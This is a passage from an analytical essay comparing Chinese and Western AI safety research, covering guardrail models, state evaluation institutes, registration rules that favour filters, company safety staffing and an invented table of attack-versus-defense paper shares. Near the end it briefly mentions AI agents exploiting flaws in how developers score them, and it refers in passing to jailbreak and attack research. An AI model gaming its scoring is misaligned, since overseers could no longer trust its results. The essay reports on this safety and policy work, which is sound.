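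A newer example is GRAM, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic and published in July 2026 as *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. It builds on a method for confining particular abilities to particular parts of a model during training, so that an operator can control access to them. The host of The Cognitive Revolution considers it essentially the same idea as the unpublished Chinese defense from the Shanghai event. One reason such work often involves a company is that few universities can afford much pretraining.

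Chinese companies have published defenses too. Alibaba's Qwen team released a family of guardrails with the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). One version sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, so services with different rules can treat controversial text differently. Another checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop a harmful answer partway through. YuFeng-XGuard (2026) was trained on 2.8 million examples, compared with about 515,000 for Nvidia's guardrail, although more examples don't necessarily make a better filter.

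Alibaba's April 2025 safety report, published with a state standards institute, gives an unusually full account of how such tools work together. According to AI Safety in China, the company keeps a library of approved answers to common questions. If a question isn't in the library, filters screen both the request and the model's reply. Alibaba adapted one filter from Meta's Prompt Guard and says its version blocks fewer harmless requests. The report also describes software that automatically generates attacks for internal testing. But most of these measures are for complying with Chinese rules, and the report does not discuss catastrophic risks.

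Universities do some of this work with companies and state institutes. After the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026, Tsinghua University and Ant Group published a security framework covering five layers of an agent's life cycle. The Beijing AI Safety Institute built a tool to audit the agent's security. CAICT, the state research institute that tests models, worked with researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing universities to disclose a vulnerability and supply a patch. AI Safety in China lists all three projects. Only the first and third have university authors, and the third is partly an attack, so a count of university work would include one or two defenses, although all three projects help protect the same agent.

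Companies' publications still don't reliably show what they do. China Economic Review reports that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 Chinese models and found only nine with safety results published at or before launch, though the developers may have run tests privately. The Cognitive Revolution, however, reports that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. Both can be true, because a company that publishes results for one model may release dozens of others without any.

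### What state institutes add

Shanghai AI Lab is the most important state-backed institute for this comparison. It co-authored about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's collection, which would be around 55 papers a year at the recent rate of about 550. Many of these probably have university co-authors and already count as university output.

The lab's best-known safety work is mostly evaluation. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* singles out OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models, and SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. In 2025 the lab also worked with Concordia AI on a plan for managing severe risks and published results from its own tests for those risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The plan is protective in a broad sense, but neither the plan nor the tests would count as a defense paper.

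*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that other state institutes, including CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also evaluate models, although the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. The national association that represents China abroad on AI safety brings these institutes together but does not appear to test models itself. Its British and American counterparts test models and conduct research.

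CAICT's published results have at times been narrow. Its first update of 2025 covered only hallucination, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the government is also building another benchmark for large models, partly out of concern about data leaks and hallucinations. Counting the state institutes' papers would therefore probably add many evaluations but only a few defenses.

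### Rules that require safeguards

Chinese companies have a strong reason to build defenses, because they can't legally offer a chatbot to the public without them. Under rules from 2023, a company must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The application includes a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages, which covers where the training data came from, how the model performs on content tests, and what the company will do in an emergency. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) reports that 748 services had completed registration by the end of 2025. A company that skips registration risks fines, suspension or removal from app stores.

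ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes what companies do to pass the regulator's review. They need a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms covering the regulator's 31 risks. They also test whether the model refuses the questions it should while still answering ordinary ones. The standard requires at least 2,000 test questions, but ChinaTalk cites a figure of 20,000 to 70,000 from the *Wall Street Journal*. Its reporter, posing as a student founder, got quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) from online vendors that prepare the paperwork. Review typically takes another two to five months.

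These rules favor filters. Because the rules apply to the service people use rather than the underlying model, a company can comply by putting a guardrail around a weakly protected model. Filters are easier to update when officials object to a new topic, since adding a term to a list takes minutes, much less time than retraining a large model. A company can also show officials a blocked-word list and test results more easily than a subtle change in how a model represents dangerous knowledge.

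Little of this work would make a good academic paper. Reviewers would not consider a longer keyword list novel, and publishing it could help people evade the company's filter. Much of the money goes to vendors instead of researchers. Baidu, ByteDance, NetEase and RealAI all sell safety services. RealAI, which offers content filtering and monitoring, also publishes research, but the paper it wrote with Tsinghua that Concordia AI highlighted in 2024 was the image attack on Western chatbots. Counting only that paper would miss RealAI's defensive work.

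The rules may also steer defensive work toward the state's concerns. ChinaTalk says that regulators have focused on political and social content and rarely emphasize weapons or misaligned models. The same software handles all six of Sangfor's new test cases. Three are jailbreak techniques, and the others are misinformation about territorial sovereignty, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and help with gambling. A foreign reader would probably accept most of these as safety problems but might see the sovereignty filter as censorship.

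Official priorities are broadening, however. In March 2026, TC260, China's main body for AI safety standards, set up a working group on AI safety led by the director of Shanghai AI Lab. AI Safety in China reports that in April TC260 listed guardrails and agent safety among its priorities for the year, and that it later published a 90-page report on agents that describes 11 threats and proposes eight standards. According to a September headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, the regulator had also flagged loss of control and biological risks. A guardrail standard could lead to more academic defense papers if it comes with public tests that researchers can try to pass, but not if companies simply hire vendors to certify their filters.

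Western companies face less direct pressure. They may build safeguards to avoid lawsuits, protect their reputations or prepare for European rules, and some believe in safety. ChinaTalk observes that philanthropy pays for much of the deeper research in the West. Foundations generally want their grantees to publish, whereas a Chinese company that has satisfied the regulator has no further need to explain how.

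### How many people work on safety in Chinese companies

Chinese companies may have small safety research teams despite strong demand for filters. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), a LessWrong post by two organizers of a Chinese AI safety community, estimates that the main companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. If that held for all nine developers in the SemiAnalysis review, the total would be 45 to 90 people.

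CMLKevin and Sun give no method for their estimate and qualify it with "afaik" (as far as I know). They know employees at several companies, some of whom have taken their courses, but they are seeking support for a plan to place their own safety staff inside these companies, so a shortage helps their case. They don't say whether they counted people who build filters or handle registration. If they left these people out, a company could have ten alignment researchers and a much larger compliance department.

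They attribute the shortage to project leaders who want senior researchers to improve the models' abilities and are unwilling to accept delays. That pressure surely exists in American companies too, and without a Western figure compiled in the same way, the estimate can't show how much the two countries differ. The estimate may also become outdated quickly. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter had headlines about a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's work to stop agents from exploiting flaws in how developers score them.

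### Counting every institution

Counting papers from companies and state institutes would probably lower the share of attack papers in both China and the West, because these organizations have models and customers to protect. But the gap between China's share and the West's could shrink or grow, depending on how much each side's companies publish. In the invented example below, companies and institutes add 30 attack papers and 130 defense papers to the Western total. In China they add either 20 attack papers and 100 defense papers or, if they publish little, 5 attack papers and 15 defense papers.

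| Papers counted | Attacks | Defenses | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese universities | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Western universities | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| All Western institutions | 330 | 330 | 50% |
| All Chinese institutions, if companies publish a lot | 220 | 200 | 52% |
| All Chinese institutions, if companies publish little | 205 | 115 | 64% |

The 7-point gap between the university shares falls to 2 points if Chinese companies publish a lot and doubles to 14 if they publish little, even if they build the same defenses in both cases. The second case seems closer to the truth, since Chinese developers release few safety results. The host of The Cognitive Revolution guesses that companies and officials in China both see setting safety standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own standards might seem to be overstepping.

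A low share of defenses at Chinese universities may therefore reflect a division of labor in which academics look for weaknesses and companies build filters without publishing much about them. The West has a similar division, but its companies seem to publish more of their work. Counting only university papers also leaves out the West's independent nonprofits, which China lacks. For example, FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro could raise the attack share of Western universities only if one of its authors also listed a university, while the same study from a Tsinghua group could raise China's share.
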